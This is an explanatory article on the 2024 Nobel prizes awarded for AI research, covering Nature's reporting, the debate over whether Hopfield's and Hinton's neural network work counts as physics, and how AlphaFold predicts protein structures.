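# Nature's coverage of the 2024 Nobel prizes for AI research

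## The two prizes and what Nature published

In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics and half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Many scientists welcomed the decision, but some did not, mostly because they thought the physics prize had gone to computer science. The journal Nature reported the awards and then the argument over them. It had also published two of the papers behind the prizes.

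The physics prize came first, on Tuesday 8 October. John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto received it "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", and split the 11 million Swedish kronor equally. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited each laureate with one kind of network in its press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024). Hopfield's network stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Hinton's, the Boltzmann machine, learns from examples what a type of pattern looks like and can then produce new ones.

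The chemistry prize followed on Wednesday 9 October. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), David Baker of the University of Washington received half "for computational protein design". Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, shared the other half "for protein structure prediction", a quarter of the prize each. Their system, AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Neither chemistry citation mentions AI.

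### What a neural network is

With ordinary software, a programmer writes down the steps and the computer follows them like a recipe. This fails for tasks that nobody knows how to spell out, such as naming the objects in a photograph. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, contrasts this approach with machine learning, in which the computer works from examples. An artificial neural network, which is what most people now mean by AI, is a program made of simple connected units called nodes. It learns the strengths of the connections from data.

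Each node holds a number. In the simplest networks that number is 0 or 1, and a node $i$ arrives at its own by taking the values $s_j$ of the nodes connected to it, multiplying each by the strength, or weight, $w_{ij}$ of the connection, and adding up the results:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} s_j$$

A node becomes 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero, and 0 otherwise. For example, if three nodes with the values 1, 0 and 1 feed a fourth through weights of 0.5, 0.9 and −0.2, the sum is 0.3 and the fourth node switches on. Changing the last weight to −0.6 lowers the sum to −0.1, so the same inputs leave the node off. Training repeatedly changes the weights in this way, following a rule that brings the network's behaviour closer to the examples.

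The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) traces the weighted sum to 1943, when the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed it as a model of how neurons cooperate. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are repeatedly active at the same time. Versions of Hebb's rule are still used to train artificial networks.

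Neural networks were small for a long time. Hopfield's 1982 article used a network of 30 nodes, which has 435 connections if every node connects to every other. He also tried 100 nodes, but that was too much for his computer. Large language models can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers.

### What it means to predict a protein's structure

Proteins drive the chemical reactions in living things and serve as hormones, antibodies and building material. A cell assembles each protein as a chain of amino acids, generally drawn from a set of 20, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists want to know it. Protein structure prediction means computing that shape from the amino acid sequence alone.

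The chemist Christian Anfinsen made a protein unfold and found that it took the same shape every time it folded up again. He concluded in 1961 that the amino acid sequence alone fixes the structure, which suggests that a program could predict one from the other. The task is hard because a protein has so many possible shapes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024) credits this point to Cyrus Levinthal, who calculated in 1969 that a chain of only 100 amino acids could in theory take at least $10^{47}$ different shapes. A chain that tried them at random would need longer than the age of the universe, yet real proteins fold in milliseconds. Folding must therefore follow some path that the sequence determines, and a program can't predict the result by trying every shape either.

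The alternative is to measure the shape in a laboratory, usually by X-ray crystallography, which is slow. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) reports that biologists have identified more than 200 million protein sequences, while the Protein Data Bank, the free public archive of experimentally determined structures, holds about 200,000 structures, or roughly one for every thousand sequences.

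It is unusually easy to tell whether a prediction method works, because the field has run a blind test called CASP every other year since 1994. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined but not yet released. Teams submit predictions, and the organisers lay each one over the measured structure. The score is the percentage of the chain's α-carbons (one per amino acid) that land within a set distance of their true position, averaged over several distances, typically between 1 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. On the hardest targets, the best entries averaged below 40 up to and including 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached about 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached about 90 in 2020, which is close to the accuracy of the experiments.

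Baker received half of the prize for work on the reverse problem, finding a sequence that will fold into a chosen shape. In 2003 his group published Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had found in nature. Its X-ray structure matched the design.

### A journal with a newsroom

Nature is a weekly that publishes both research papers and journalism. Scientists submit the papers, and outside specialists review them before the editors accept them. Nature also employs reporters, who cover science wherever it appears. It has combined research and news since its first issue, on 4 November 1869, which was meant to bring news of discoveries to the public as well as to scientists. By its 150th anniversary, Nature was publishing more than 850 research papers a year and about 3,000 pieces of news, opinion and analysis. "Published in Nature" can therefore refer to peer-reviewed research,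 like the AlphaFold paper, or to news stories, like the articles on the Nobel prizes.

Nature's journalists work independently of the teams that assess manuscripts and have editorial independence from the publisher, Springer Nature, according to a copy of its *Journalistic Principles* on an outside website. Helen Pearson, the chief magazine editor, oversees the journalism and opinion, and Magdalena Skipper is editor in chief. In *Why we stand by our journalism and journalists now more than ever*, Pearson and Skipper promised to correct errors but to resist pressure to change copy they are confident is right. These are the editors' own descriptions of how they work, and the articles are better evidence of it.

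Nature ran a news article on each announcement day: "Physics Nobel scooped by machine-learning pioneers" and "Chemistry Nobel goes to developers of AlphaFold AI that predicts protein structures". The text of these articles was not available for this reference.

### The debate report

A third article, *AI Comes to the Nobels* by Davide Castelvecchi, Ewen Callaway and Diana Kwon (2024), came out on Thursday 10 October, two days after the physics announcement. The article (the "debate report" for short) gathered researchers' reactions to both prizes. Scientific American republished it with permission under the full headline "AI Comes to the Nobels: Double Win Sparks Debate about Scientific Fields".

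Scientific American's short piece *AI Comes to the Nobels* has an opening paragraph, then seven paragraphs on physics and five on chemistry. The physics paragraphs cover the dispute over whether machine learning counts as physics, and the chemistry paragraphs are mostly about how much AlphaFold owed to earlier work. The last paragraph covers the history of the prizes, which have gone to practical inventions as well as pure science since 1901.

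Judging by the eight people the article quotes, the debate in its headline is about the physics prize. Six of them comment on that prize. Two object to it: Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, and Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. The other four defend the award or at least find physics in the work. Only Jumper, a laureate, and David Jones of University College London, who collaborated with DeepMind on the first AlphaFold, comment on the chemistry prize. According to the line under the headline, some researchers were disappointed by "the focus on computational methods" across both prizes, but nobody in the article objects to the chemistry award.

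The article also can't show how common each view was. Three reporters found eight people to quote within two days, taking Pritchard's comment from a post on X and Jumper's from a press briefing. The quotes are enough to establish that there was a disagreement and what the main positions were, but little more. Hinton is not among the eight, and the article doesn't mention his warnings about AI.

### Nature's own connection to the prizes

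Nature is more closely linked to the chemistry prize than to the physics prize. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), published in Nature on 15 July 2021, described AlphaFold2. The paper has 34 authors, with Jumper first and Hassabis last. The chemistry committee cites it for the breakthrough, and the physics committee cites it as the most spectacular scientific result so far from deep learning (the use of networks with many layers).

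Nature's link to the physics prize is a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams on backpropagation, a method of training layered networks. The network processes a training example and produces an output. The method measures the squared difference between that output and the right answer, then works back from the output layer to calculate how much a small change in each weight (the strength of a connection) would raise or lower this error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and the process repeats.

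This made it possible to train hidden layers, the nodes between input and output. Without them, a network can't learn even the rule "one or the other but not both". Suppose a single node switches on when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two inputs and $b$ is a constant. It has to be on when exactly one input is 1, so $w_1 + b$ and $w_2 + b$ must both be positive. It has to be off when both inputs are 0, so $b$ can't be positive. But then $w_1 + w_2 + b$ is also positive, and the node wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had reinvented a scheme that others had already applied to related problems. The committee considered it more important that they had shown networks with a hidden layer could learn tasks that are impossible without one.

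This second link is weaker than it may sound. Neither of the two networks in the physics press release first appeared in Nature. Hopfield published his in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1982, and Hinton and two co-authors described the Boltzmann machine's learning algorithm in *Cognitive Science* in 1985. The press release does not mention backpropagation. Three of the 52 numbered references in the physics committee's background document are to Nature. The chemistry document has 47 references, including 11 to Nature and 14 to its rival *Science*, where Baker's Top7 paper appeared. A journal as prominent as Nature will have ties to many Nobel prizes, and these ties aren't obviously unusual.

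One of those 11 chemistry references is a 2020 Nature news story, "'It will change everything': AI makes gigantic leap in solving protein structures", which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited for its chart of CASP scores over the years. Ewen Callaway wrote the story, and four years later he was one of the three reporters who wrote the debate report. He had therefore covered AlphaFold's success as very important well before the Nobel committee reached the same judgement.

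This gives Nature an interest in the prizes looking well deserved, since a Nobel for a paper reflects well on the journal that published it. Readers are entitled to know that, but the debate report, as Scientific American ran it, does not mention that Nature published either paper. The omission is probably minor, as the journal's name is on both papers. It is also not evidence that the interest shaped the reporting, and the article's content mildly suggests that it didn't. The article turns almost immediately to two researchers who think the physics prize went to the wrong field, and it quotes Jones saying that AlphaFold involved no radical change in the underlying science. The chemistry coverage is the thinnest part, because both people quoted had worked on AlphaFold. Loyalty to a Nature paper could explain that choice, but so could a deadline one day after the announcement.

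## Whether the physics prize was for physics

Moments after the announcement, physicists began complaining on social media that the prize had gone to work outside their field. Pritchard, quoted in Scientific American's report on the debate, had nothing against neural networks but found it "hard to see that this is a physics discovery", and guessed that "the Nobel got hit by AI hype". Hossenfelder placed the work in computer science. She also minded the lost publicity, though this complaint holds only if the work wasn't physics. In her view, the prize is the one day a year when friends and family remember that they know a physicist and might ask about the discovery.

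The people on the other side give different answers. Matt Strassler, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, says the research combined physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience, and so belongs to all four fields. Giorgio Parisi of Sapienza University of Rome, who shared the 2021 physics prize, wants the prize to keep spreading into new areas because physics itself has widened. Lenka Zdeborová, who studies the statistical physics of computation in Lausanne, argues that researchers need physicists' way of thinking to study machine learning. This may well be true, but it gives little reason to think that Hopfield and Hinton discovered any physics.

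Anil Ananthaswamy, a science writer whose books include *Why Machines Learn*, makes the most specific defence, and the only one that can be checked against the mathematics. He grants that the work might not be theoretical physics in the purest sense, but says it is rooted in physics concepts such as energy, and that Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines "are both energy-based models".

### Energy in a Hopfield network

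Hopfield's half of the prize rests largely on one article, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of how simple parts produce complex behaviour across the sciences. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) asked whether a large group of simple neurons could have a memory as a property of the whole, the way a large group of atoms can have a magnetic orientation. He wanted a network that would find an item from part of its content, whereas computers usually find it by its address. In one of his examples, the network should produce a full physics reference from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", or even from a misspelling of the name.

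In the simplest version, every node (or unit) connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions. The arithmetic is easiest if each unit takes the value 1 or −1. Hopfield used 1 and 0, but adjusting the units' thresholds converts one version into the other. The energy function then assigns a number to each state of the network:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} s_i s_j$$

The sum counts every pair twice, and the ½ corrects for this. Two units lower the energy if they have the same value and a positive weight between them, or opposite values and a negative weight.

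A network of four units can store the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) if each weight is $w_{ij} = x_i x_j$, where $x_i$ is the pattern's value for unit $i$. The weight is then 1 for the two pairs of units with matching values (the first and third, and the second and fourth) and −1 for the other four pairs. In the stored state, each of the six pairs contributes −1 to $E$, so $E = -6$. Flipping the first unit gives (−1, −1, 1, −1). The three pairs that include it then contribute 1 each, while the other three still contribute −1 each, so $E = 0$.

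To repair the damage, the first unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the result:

$$h_1 = (-1)(-1) + (1)(1) + (-1)(-1) = 3$$

The sum is positive, so the unit becomes 1. This returns the network to the stored pattern, with an energy of −6. The result is the same if another unit updates first, because each of the other three has a weighted sum that agrees with its present value, so it doesn't change.

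Recall becomes less reliable as more units flip. If two of the four units flip, the energy is 2, and the outcome depends on which unit updates first. The network may recover the pattern or settle into the mirror image (−1, 1, −1, 1), which also has an energy of −6. To store several patterns, the network adds up the products $x_i x_j$ for all of them. This method, a form of Hebb's rule, can create extra low-energy states that match none of the patterns.

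The energy function makes it possible to prove that the network always settles. As Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, sets out, changing unit $i$ from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ changes the energy by

$$\Delta E = -(s_i' - s_i) h_i$$

An update flips a unit only if its value disagrees with the sign of $h_i$, so each flip lowers the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop. The proof requires equal weights in both directions between each pair of units, and units that update one at a time. If all the units update at once, the network can alternate between two states forever.

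### Whether the energy is physical

Physicists already had this equation. It gives the energy of a magnet in the Ising model, in which each atom's spin points up or down and each pair of spins has lower energy either when aligned or when opposed. Hopfield wrote that his network was "isomorphic with an Ising model". With a random mixture of positive and negative weights, the network resembles a spin glass, a magnetic material in which the pairs can't all be in their lower-energy arrangement at once and which has many low-energy states. Hopfield proposed using such states as memories.

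A sceptic can reply that a computer program isn't physics just because it shares an equation with a magnet. The −6 in the example isn't measured in joules or any other unit. In *Learning About Learning*, Caprioti, Haas and colleagues (2026) propose teaching the model to physics undergraduates, but even they warn students that the network's energy, unlike a magnet's, is a mathematical construct and shouldn't be taken literally. Ananthaswamy's phrase "energy-based" is therefore accurate but does little by itself to show that the work was physics.

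The better evidence is that physicists used the equivalence to learn something new about the network. Hopfield had estimated from his simulations that a network of $N$ units could hold about $0.15N$ random patterns before recall broke down. In 1985 and 1987 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky applied the statistical mechanics of spin glasses, which Parisi had helped to develop, and got a limit of about $0.138N$. William Bialek, a Princeton physicist who calls Hopfield a mentor and friend, explains in *Moving boundaries* (2024) that this limit is a true phase transition in very large networks, so recall emerges in the same sense as magnetism does. The mathematics doesn't depend on their friendship. Spin-glass physics also gained a new question. Caprioti and colleagues note that physicists had previously asked how many low-energy states a spin glass has, and had little interest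 in which ones.

One of Hopfield's own results complicates the defence. He simulated networks with unequal weights in the two directions, and they still usually settled into a stable state, even though the energy function no longer guarantees that they will. This supports his view, typical of a physicist, that collective behaviour often persists when the details change. It also means that a network can work as a memory without strictly having an energy to minimise.

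### The Boltzmann machine

Hopfield's network only ever moves downhill, so it can get stuck in a poor low-energy state. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, who had taken his PhD under Hopfield, added noise. In a Boltzmann machine, the weighted sum sets only the probability that a unit switches on, and the network sometimes moves to a state of higher energy. After enough updates, the probability of finding it in a state $s$ is

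$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z} e^{-E(s)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a "temperature" that sets the amount of noise, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use for matter in equilibrium at a given temperature.

In the four-unit example at $T = 2$, the stored state is $e^{6/2}$ (about 20) times as probable as a given state with one unit flipped. The network would spend about 40% of its time in the stored pattern, 40% in its mirror image and 20% in the other 14 states. At $T = 6$, the stored state would be only 2.7 times as probable as a given state with one unit flipped. Hopfield's simulations were effectively at zero temperature, as Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) points out.

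Hinton and Sejnowski also added hidden units, which don't directly represent any part of the data but can come to represent its underlying causes. In a line drawing, for example, the visible units might represent lines on the page and the hidden units the edges of a solid object. The training data doesn't include correct values for the hidden units, so the network has to find useful weights without them.

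Hinton (2024), in *Boltzmann Machines*, his Nobel lecture, describes the learning rule as alternating between waking and sleep. In the wake phase, the visible units are fixed to a training example while the hidden units settle into equilibrium. The rule then adds a small amount to the weight between any two connected units that are both on. In the sleep phase all the units run freely, and the rule subtracts the same amount from the weight between any two that are both on. On average, the change is

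$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \left( p_{ij}^{\text{data}} - p_{ij}^{\text{free}} \right)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that units $i$ and $j$ are on together in each phase and $\eta$ is a small step size. Learning lowers the energy of states that fit the data and raises the energy of what Hinton calls the network's fantasies. The changes average out to zero once each pair is on together as often in sleep as in waking.

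The case for physics is stronger here than with Hopfield's network, because temperature and equilibrium are part of the method. The learning rule improves the network's fit to the data because the network follows the Boltzmann distribution. But Hinton and Sejnowski found a way for a machine to learn, which isn't a physics discovery if such a discovery has to be a new fact about matter.

### The weaker link to later networks

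Ananthaswamy concedes that the connection with physics became more tenuous as machine learning developed, particularly with the feed-forward techniques that made networks easier to train. In a feed-forward network, signals travel only from the input layer towards the output. If unit $i$ feeds unit $j$, then $j$ never feeds $i$, whereas Hopfield's proof needs equal weights in both directions. A feed-forward network therefore doesn't reach its answer by descending an energy landscape. In 1982, Hopfield contrasted his network with perceptrons, an earlier type whose connections mostly ran forward, and attributed all his interesting results to strong backward connections.

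Backpropagation, which trains feed-forward networks, needs the chain rule from calculus but no temperature or equilibrium. The error it reduces is a bit like an energy, since training moves the weights downhill, but so is anything that a method minimises in small steps. Physics Today reports that backpropagation on feed-forward networks is the basis of almost all of today's systems, including ChatGPT, while the original Boltzmann machine was too slow for most practical uses. Even Bialek, who strongly supports the prize, describes large language models as "very far from" both laureates' networks.

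Hinton used a form of Boltzmann machine to help backpropagation train deeper networks. By the early 2000s, backpropagation worked well on networks with a couple of layers but became impractically slow at around five, because some of the calculated adjustments were tiny. Hinton turned to the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has no connections among its hidden units or among its visible ones. With the visible units fixed, the hidden units reach equilibrium in a single step. Researchers could train one such machine on the data, use its hidden states as the data for a second, and repeat the process for further layers. The resulting weights gave backpropagation a good starting point.

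Hinton says this mattered between 2006 and 2011, after which researchers found other ways to start the training. He compares the stacked machines to an enzyme because they helped the field make a transition and were then no longer needed. Graham Taylor, a former student of Hinton's, told Physics Today that fast graphics processors might have brought about deep learning anyway. He thinks the excitement at least drew in new students and ideas.

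Ananthaswamy's concession therefore somewhat weakens the case for the prize. The prize was for discoveries and inventions that "enable" machine learning, so a full defence has to show both that the work was physics and that it enabled today's AI. But current systems don't use the two networks that are most clearly physics, and backpropagation, which has the clearest practical importance, owes little to physics. The two networks do have a real historical link to today's AI. Bialek seems about right that ChatGPT might have been possible without either network, but that researchers actually got there through them.

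The philosopher Peter Ludlow is happy for computer scientists to win physics prizes but thinks the Nobel organisation misled the public about this one. In *About that Nobel Prize in Physics*, he says that Boltzmann machines have no real role in large language models or any other part of current AI. That fairly describes how today's models work, but it leaves out the years when restricted Boltzmann machines helped deep learning get started. In 2016 Hopfield and Dmitry Krotov changed the energy function so that a network could store far more patterns. Other researchers later connected such networks to the transformer, the design behind large language models, but this connection doesn't show that the 1982 article led to the transformer.

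### How far physics extends

The magazine Physics World had expected a prize for condensed-matter research, perhaps on metamaterials or twisted graphene. But in *AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, Matin Durrani (2024) backed the committee and rejected the charge of AI hype. He argues that Hopfield is a condensed-matter physicist who used the physics of spin glasses, and that physicists would have complained of being overlooked if Hopfield and Hinton had won the medicine prize. He is probably right about the complaints, but they wouldn't prove that the work was physics.

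John Wettlaufer and Hans Hansson, both former members of the Nobel physics committee, offer a better argument in *John Wettlaufer and Hans Hansson on the 2024 Nobel Prize* (2024). They say that, applications aside, the award is for showing how complex patterns and functions can emerge in physical systems, from brains to electronic circuits. This describes Hopfield's article well and sounds much more like physics than the official citation, which mentions machine learning but not emergence.

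The committee wrote that neural networks had "extended" the boundaries of physics to include life and computation. That concedes part of Hossenfelder's point, because it implies that these subjects used to be outside physics. Bialek answers that the boundaries have always moved. For decades, general relativity was studied mostly in mathematics departments, and some physicists once dismissed the study of solids as "squalid state physics". These examples show that physicists have sometimes defined their field too narrowly, but solids and gravity are parts of nature. Physics Today acknowledges that defining physics as the study of the natural world would arguably exclude artificial neural networks.

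Hopfield defines physics by method rather than by subject matter. He titled his Nobel lecture *Physics is a point of view* (2024), and Bialek quotes an earlier essay in which Hopfield lists the atom, his bicycle and the washing machine as incidental subject matter. For Hopfield, the central idea is "that the world is understandable", meaning that one can take anything apart, experiment on it and arrive at a quantitative account of its behaviour. Both networks qualify by this standard, but so would much chemistry and engineering, which makes it a poor test of whether a discovery belongs in the physics prize. Bialek takes a narrower view, saying that not everything is physics, but that physicists bring new kinds of question to other fields, and the resulting problems can become part of physics.

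Hinton's prize is harder to classify as physics than Hopfield's. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he recalls that his first reaction to the call from Stockholm was "I don't do physics". He thought it might be a prank, and described himself as really a psychologist trying to understand the brain. In *A new kind of science*, the physicists Hansen and Succi (2026) write that the statistical physics community greeted Hopfield's award with great satisfaction, while Hinton's came as "a bit of a surprise" because his distinction was mainly in computer science. They still accept that his work related to physics.

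Alex Hansen and Sauro Succi worry more about what machine learning is doing to science. They define a model's fitting efficiency as

$$f = \frac{D}{P}$$

where $D$ is the amount of data that the model fits and $P$ is the number of adjustable parameters it needs. Physicists want $f$ to be as large as possible. Newton's law of gravitation covers apples, billiard balls and the Moon with a single measured constant. Large language models are at the other extreme, which Hansen and Succi describe as having more parameters than data, and they often work anyway without a theory that explains why.

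This is awkward for Hopfield's definition. His own network is understandable in the sense he means, because its weights follow from one short formula, but the systems that made the prize newsworthy are not. Zdeborová's argument is more useful here, because physicists have already started explaining those systems. For example, Sara Solla of Northwestern University credits Surya Ganguli with showing that backpropagation rarely gets stuck because most of the apparent high-lying minima have at least one direction that still leads down.

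### Who else deserved credit

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI built on neural networks alone. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, he accepts that Hinton made major contributions but finds it unclear "what he specifically won the prize for, or how that has advanced physics". He reads the citation as crediting Hinton with inventing backpropagation, and objects that Hinton didn't invent it.

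Marcus supports this with a message that the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg sent to a mailing list for neural-network researchers. Grossberg wrote that Paul Werbos had developed backpropagation into its modern form, with worked examples, in his 1974 Harvard thesis, and that David Parker rediscovered it in 1982. Both preceded the 1986 Nature paper. In Grossberg's view, Werbos failed only to market his work, and "good marketing does not imply priority".

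Grossberg isn't a neutral judge of this history. In *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*, Grossberg (2025) says that he introduced the biological neural network paradigm in 1957, as a first-year student, and refers to 17 serious problems with backpropagation. But he credits backpropagation to Werbos, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences agrees that the 1986 method was a reinvention, so he is probably right that Werbos came first. This is a weak objection to the prize, though, because the announcement based Hinton's share on the Boltzmann machine.

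Hopfield had predecessors as well. Dehghani lists Shun'ichi Amari, James Anderson, Teuvo Kohonen and William Little, who had all worked on associative memories or networks with feedback by the early 1970s. Hopfield's article cites earlier work for its storage rule. His contribution was to combine these pieces with an energy function, so that recalling a memory meant settling into a low-energy state. Ludlow traces the Boltzmann machine's idea of association back to Thomas Hobbes and complains that the Nobel organisation ignored earlier thinkers. That complaint is too harsh, because the academy's background document discusses McCulloch, Pitts and Hebb.

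Sejnowski has the strongest claim to a share of the prize. Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that they had worked equally on the theory of Boltzmann machines and that Sejnowski "could easily have been the third person named". (A Nobel science prize can have up to three laureates.) In the 1980s the two were so convinced they had found out how the brain works that they expected a prize in physiology or medicine, and they agreed to split the money if only one of them won. In 2024 Hinton offered Sejnowski half of his share. Sejnowski refused because the award also recognised later work in which he was less involved, so they used the money to set up a prize in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works".

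## What the chemistry prize rewarded

The chemistry prize raised similar but quieter questions about field and credit. Chemistry World's *Did AI just win the Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry?* describes comments on X that praised the winners of both prizes, though many held that the awards recognised AI rather than the winners' own achievements. This is doubtful for chemistry, because Baker's half of the prize rests on work that began without machine learning, and AlphaFold relied heavily on what biologists already knew about proteins.

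### How related sequences reveal a shape

According to the debate report in Scientific American, one key input to AlphaFold is the sequences of related proteins from different organisms. Many species have their own version of the same protein, with much the same shape but different amino acids at many positions. Suppose two oppositely charged amino acids touch in the folded protein and attract each other. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein, but a second mutation that reverses the other can repair it. Over many generations the two positions tend to change together, even if they are far apart along the chain.

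A program can search for such pairs by lining up the related sequences in a table, with one sequence in each row, and comparing the columns. One simple measure of how strongly columns $i$ and $j$ vary together is their mutual information:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

Here $p_i(a)$ is the share of sequences with amino acid $a$ in column $i$, and $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share with $a$ in column $i$ and $b$ in column $j$. Suppose half the sequences have positively charged lysine in the first column and negatively charged glutamate in the second, and the other half have the reverse. If the columns varied independently, each of the four combinations would appear in a quarter of the sequences, and $I_{ij}$ would be 0. Instead, only two combinations appear, each in half the sequences, and $I_{ij}$ is 1. A high value makes contact likely but not certain,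 because two positions that both touch a third can also vary together.

In *Starting at Go*, an essay on AlphaFold's origins, Rothman (2023) traces the idea to a 1994 paper. By the time DeepMind started, researchers were already predicting structures this way, and some had begun to build the idea into deep learning. Jumper and colleagues had AlphaFold learn which positions depend on each other, rather than giving it a fixed formula for correlation. During training, they hid or altered random entries in the table and made the network fill in the originals.

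The network also receives the protein's own sequence and, where available, the structures of a few similar proteins. Its first stage keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. It updates the pair table by considering amino acids three at a time, because the distances between them have to be consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. The second stage turns the tables into coordinates. It starts with every amino acid at the same point and moves and rotates each one separately, without at first forcing them to form an unbroken chain. AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.

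Accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 brings only small gains. When Jumper and colleagues reran the 2020 CASP proteins, removing either of two large sequence databases lowered the average score by less than a point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points.

### The archive behind the training

AlphaFold also needed known structures to learn from, and these came from the Protein Data Bank. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, write that the prizewinning work of all three laureates "depended critically" on open access to the archive. Both work for the archive, so they have a reason to stress this, but Jumper agrees. "Each data point is years of effort from someone," he said at DeepMind's press briefing.

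AlphaFold2's developers trained it only on protein structures released by 30 April 2018, fewer than the roughly 200,000 that the Protein Data Bank held in 2024.

The team supplemented this data with predicted structures. They trained a first network on the archive and used it to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the archive, and the new network was considerably more accurate. The archive was still essential, since the first network had learned protein structure from it.

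### How much was new

Jones, the DeepMind collaborator who saw no radical change in the underlying science, credits the team with combining existing ideas unusually well. He regards the prize as partly a recognition of knowledge that structural and computational biologists had built up over many years. Jumper's account is compatible with this. He denied that his team had simply "pressed the AI button" and gone home, and described repeated attempts to build researchers' understanding of proteins into the network's design.

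The project's history supports Jumper on how hard this was. In 2018 the first AlphaFold produced the best structure for 25 of 43 test proteins, compared with 3 for the next best method, but its median error was still 6.6 ångströms. Hassabis told Rothman's source that about six months later the team realised this version would never be accurate enough to be useful to biologists. They started again, and for another six months to a year the new system did worse than the old one. In 2020 AlphaFold2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

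Rival teams had the same archive and could read the same papers, so a gap this large suggests that DeepMind added something important. Much of it seems to have been in the design. After DeepMind outlined its methods at the 2020 CASP meeting, Baker's group tried combinations of them, added its own ideas and built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold2's accuracy. The two groups published within days of each other in 2021.

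Jones is therefore probably right about the science of proteins, where AlphaFold relied on established ideas, but his description understates the role of the machine learning. Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the network one at a time and found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy, which fits a long engineering effort better than one decisive insight.

### Baker's half

According to the debate report, Baker won for protein design "that did not employ machine learning". *When artificial intelligence meets protein research*, a 2025 article, presents his award as another area where AI is pushing boundaries. The debate report is more accurate about the work that made his name. Physics Today's *Protein designers and modelers share 2024 chemistry Nobel* (2024) explains that his program Rosetta, developed in the 1990s, assembles fragments of known protein structures into a new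 form by searching for a low-energy arrangement. Computing power was so scarce that Baker set up a project for volunteers to run the calculations on their home computers.

But the debate report's phrase is too broad for David Baker's whole career, which includes RoseTTAFold. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) also mentions the proteins his group has made since 2003, including ones for vaccines, drugs and tiny sensors. AI now helps greatly with designing such proteins. So half of the chemistry prize was for AI, and the rest was for a field that AI has since changed.

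### Whether AlphaFold thinks like a chemist

Some critics said the work was biology rather than chemistry. The New World's *Who won the Nobel Prizes of 2024?* (2024) dismisses this as a common gripe about the prize. It identifies a deeper complaint, that AlphaFold solves the problem by using enough computing power, not by "thinking like a chemist".

The part about computing power is weak. Training a model took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, far less computing than large language models need, though that figure excludes the failed versions.

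AlphaFold predicts a protein's final structure without modelling how the chain folds. A chemist would also like to know which forces pull the chain into shape and in what order. Jumper and colleagues say they trained AlphaFold to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which isn't quite the same as finding the most stable one. They run a standard physical model of the forces between atoms at the end, but it only corrects impossible bonds and clashes and doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

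The network may still have learned some physics. *Chemistry Nobel Awarded for an AI System That Predicts Protein Structures* (Ball, 2024) describes a test in which researchers trained AlphaFold on artificial data about related sequences, generated with software that minimises a protein's energy. They concluded that AlphaFold's predictions do reflect the underlying energy landscape. Another study looked at proteins that switch between two shapes. When AlphaFold predicted these correctly, it seemed to rely more on memorised structures than on anything it had learned about the energies. Peter Wolynes, a theoretical chemist at Rice University, adds that AlphaFold's dependence on related sequences makes it too confident in a single shape. These findings can all be true, since a network could learn a rough version of the physics and use memorised structures where that fails.

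Rothman compares AlphaFold to Kepler, whose laws predicted the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them. The comparison seems fair, because AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape but gives biologists no general principles of folding.

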